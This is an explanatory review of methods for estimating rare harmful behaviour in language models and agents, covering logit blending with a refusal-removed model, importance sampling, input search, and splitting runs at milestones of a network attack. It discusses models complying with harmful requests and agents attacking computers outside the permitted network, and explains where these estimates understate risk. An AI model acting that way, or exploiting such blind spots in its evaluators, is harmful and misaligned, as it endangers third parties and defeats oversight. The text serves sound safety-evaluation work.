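A forum post from May 2026 uses an altered model without reweighting the results. It blends the logits (the scores a model converts into token probabilities) of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version altered to no longer refuse requests. The blend runs from fully altered to fully real. As it approaches the real model, harmful answers become rarer, and below a rate of 50% the logarithm of the rate falls in roughly a straight line. The analyst fits the line where harmful answers are common enough to count, then extends it to estimate the real model's rate.

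The straight line replaces the Weibull shape as the main assumption. To test it, the two researchers started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that the real model refused 100 times in a row. They then measured how well the method could tell requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. The claim that the method needs 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling refers to this sorting task. The sorting would be just as good if every estimate were 100 times too low, so the result is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison used an altered model without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

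The line can miss a second kind of failure, just as a fitted Weibull can miss a shortcut. Suppose one kind of harmful answer falls steadily from 50% in the altered model to 1 in a million in the real one, while another stays at 1 in 10,000 in every blend. With 100 runs per blend, the analyst stops seeing failures about a third of the way to the real model. The line through the visible points predicts a risk of 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low.

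### Searching for the inputs that cause failures

Importance sampling can also change the inputs instead of the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, studied small models that always choose the most likely next token, so only the input is random. They estimated how often random text would make a model produce a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities using 4.3 billion random inputs, but limited each method they tested to 65,536 runs of the model.

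Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely and weighted them to correct for this. The others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better of these split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. It relies on the assumption that the parts are independent, just as a Weibull extrapolation relies on an assumed shape. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and the recombination method also beat plain sampling.

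Importance sampling is not always the best method. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Searching for an input that produces a given hash is hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. The 2024 study had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator would not normally know. Without that adjustment, the best method depended on how they scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their own method did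 best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the inputs that make models fail at school mathematics. (Five nines means a success rate of 99.999%.) The researchers changed the names and numbers in nine word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, and counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers was wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, samples those values more often, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

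The main assumption here is that failures cluster on a few values. Kim and colleagues checked the results by drawing 100 sets of samples and counting how often the 99% interval contained a reference value based on a much larger sample. They report efficiency gains only for settings that passed this check. The largest gain was 156-fold, but most were below tenfold. They found almost no gain on a problem where one model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out.

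The failure rates they quote are mostly far above the 0.001% that five nines allows, with the lowest at 0.025%. When they saw no failures, they used the exact bound, which puts the failure rate at no more than 0.00053% for a million samples at 99% confidence. To save computing, they drew the samples from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per version, so a million samples contain less information than a million fresh tests.

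### What happens to the weights in a long run

In principle, importance sampling also works for an agent. Given what has happened so far, the responses of the tools and computers it uses have the same probability under both models, so they cancel out of the ratio. That leaves only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens, but an agent can produce a great many tokens.

The logarithm of a run's weight is the sum of log(p/q) over those tokens. Suppose the altered model's tokens are on average about 1% less likely under the real model, so that log(p/q) averages about -0.01. Over 100,000 tokens, the sum is about -1,000, and a typical weight is exp(-1,000), or about 1/10^434. Yet the weights of all possible runs must average 1. Nearly all of that average comes from runs with enormous weights, which are so rare that no evaluator would ever see one.

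Statisticians call this weight degeneracy and measure it with the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is run i's share of the total weight. The effective sample size is 500 when 500 runs have equal weight and close to 1 when a single run has nearly all the weight. *LatticeBridge* (2026), a method for generating structured text, recalculates this number as the text grows and resamples when the number gets too low.

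If the log-weights are normally distributed, their variance must be twice the average total log-ratio for the weights to average 1. The effective sample size is then roughly the number of runs times exp(-0.02 × tokens), which gives the following figures.

| Tokens written by the agent | Average total log-ratio | Altered runs worth one real run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7 |
| 500 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 485 million |
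| 100,000 | 1,000 | more than 10^868 |

The altered model also fails more often, which offsets some of this loss. If it fails in 20% of runs and the real model fails in 1 in 10,000, the altered model's runs are 2,000 times as likely to fail. If the weights of failing runs vary as much as those of all runs, the loss cancels this advantage at about 380 tokens, and plain sampling is more accurate for longer runs.

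The ideal altered model would behave exactly like the real model in the runs where the real model fails. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, its total log-ratio would be ln(10,000), or 9.2, regardless of the run's length. Over 100,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0001 per token, a hundredth of the figure above. An altered model therefore has to be almost identical to the real one except at the few points that determine whether the run fails.

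Short answers have such a point near the beginning. A model usually refuses after starting with "I can't provide" and complies after starting with "I can provide". This is probably why it helps to switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. If the event depends on one known decision by an agent, such as whether to attack a computer outside the permitted network, an evaluator could alter the model for only 50 tokens at that point, which would keep the weights manageable. Completing a 32-step attack depends on too many decisions for this to work.

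A reply to the forum post suggests training the altered model to differ from the real one only where this makes a failure more likely, and switching back to the real model once the total ratio reaches a limit. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns that multiplies the ratios for all turns. They have not tested it, and their experiments cover only single answers from models that do not reason at length first.

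Even with manageable weights, an altered model has to be able to produce the event. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to attack a network but not more skilled at it. If the real model can't find a way in, the altered model won't either. The same limitation applies to extrapolating between two models. That method doesn't use weights that can degenerate, but it needs perhaps 1,000 runs across the different blends. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, so 1,000 runs would cost $85,000.

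### Splitting a run at its milestones

Splitting makes rare events common without altering the model. The evaluator divides the run into stages, saves the state of every run that reaches a milestone, and starts many new runs from the saved states. If a successful run has to pass milestones 1 and 2 before it reaches the event, then

P(event) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(event, given 2).

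Three stages with a probability of 10% each give 1 in 1,000.

Suppose an evaluator starts 300 runs and 30 reach the first milestone. The evaluator then starts 300 new runs, each from one of those 30 states chosen at random, and repeats this at the second milestone. If 30 runs get through each stage, the estimate is (30/300)³, or 1 in 1,000. Its relative variance is approximately the sum of (1 - pₖ)/(M × pₖ) over the stages, where pₖ is the probability of getting through stage k and M is the number of runs per stage. Here the relative error is about 30%. Plain sampling would need about 11,100 complete runs for the same accuracy, while these 900 runs each cover only part of the attack.

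Splitting can also estimate the chance of success within 5 million tokens. Each saved state has to record how many tokens the run has used, and new runs started from that state can use only what is left. The 900 runs would use at most 4.5 billion tokens, compared with up to 56 billion for plain sampling. The evaluator observes every stage directly under the 5-million-token limit, so they don't have to assume a shape for F(t).

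*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which uses splitting to study failures in communication networks, requires a simulator that can resume from a saved state with fresh randomness each time. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) recommends moderate stage probabilities, because low ones make the estimate too variable and high ones require many stages. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis by Paul Glasserman and colleagues, which suggests keeping the number of runs roughly stable from stage to stage. With a stage probability of 10%, this means about ten new runs from each saved state.

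Splitting is still unreliable with only ten runs per stage. If each run has a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten does, which makes the estimate zero. If just one does, all later runs start from the same state, so their results all depend on how favorable that state happens to be. Error bars calculated as if those runs were independent are then too narrow.

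A shortcut can also bypass the milestones. The evaluator can allow for this by counting a run as past a milestone if it has reached that point or any later one, but this only helps if at least one run takes the shortcut. If the agent finds it in 2% of first-stage runs, 300 runs will almost certainly include it, but ten usually won't.

### Splitting for AI agents

Saving an agent's state means saving both its environment and everything it has read and written so far. *SPROUT* (2026) does this for agents that write software, though it restarts runs to train agents, not to estimate probabilities. After each turn, it saves the disk of the agent's virtual computer and the conversation up to that point. It forbids background processes so that everything in the environment that lasts between turns is on the disk. The state of a network attack would be harder to save, because an attack can leave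 open connections and running programs on several computers.

Other work on language models uses splitting for smaller problems. Parulekar and Liu's method applies it to a model's internal activations. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats this until the token appears. The changes follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so this version of splitting does depend on an assumed shape. Some of the method's large underestimates came from a poor fit in the tail. *LatticeBridge* copies its most promising partial texts, but uses the copying to direct the search because the resulting estimate is no longer exact.

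The closest method in agent evaluations starts the agent from states the evaluator has prepared. Phuong and colleagues introduced it in 2024. They divided dangerous tasks into milestones and ran the agent a few times from the start of each stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such tests show when every run fails.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at each of three stages and none succeeds. If the stages are equally hard, the 95% upper bound on the chance of passing each one is 9.5%, the same as the bound from thirty complete runs without a success. Equal probabilities are the worst case, so the bound on the chance of passing all three stages in a row is 9.5% cubed, or 0.086%.

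The improvement depends on the stages being as hard from the prepared states as in a real attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests cannot check it. The agent's chance of success at each stage must not exceed its chance from the prepared state, whatever it has done before. The agent also must not skip a milestone or find another route.

An agent that sometimes has a crucial insight would violate the assumption. Suppose it has the insight in 10% of runs and passes every stage in those runs, but fails in all others. Separate tests from prepared states would give a 10% chance at each stage and an overall probability of 1 in 1,000, when the true probability is 1 in 10. Splitting from the agent's own saved states would estimate this correctly, because the runs that pass the first stage already have the insight and so pass the other stages. Yanambaka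 Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

The bound also depends on how much progress an agent keeps after a failed attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a task has four milestones and the agent has failed ten times at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the results support that bound for only ten attempts. An attacker who has broken into one computer can usually keep that access while trying the next, so the ten-attempt limit is probably more accurate for a network attack.
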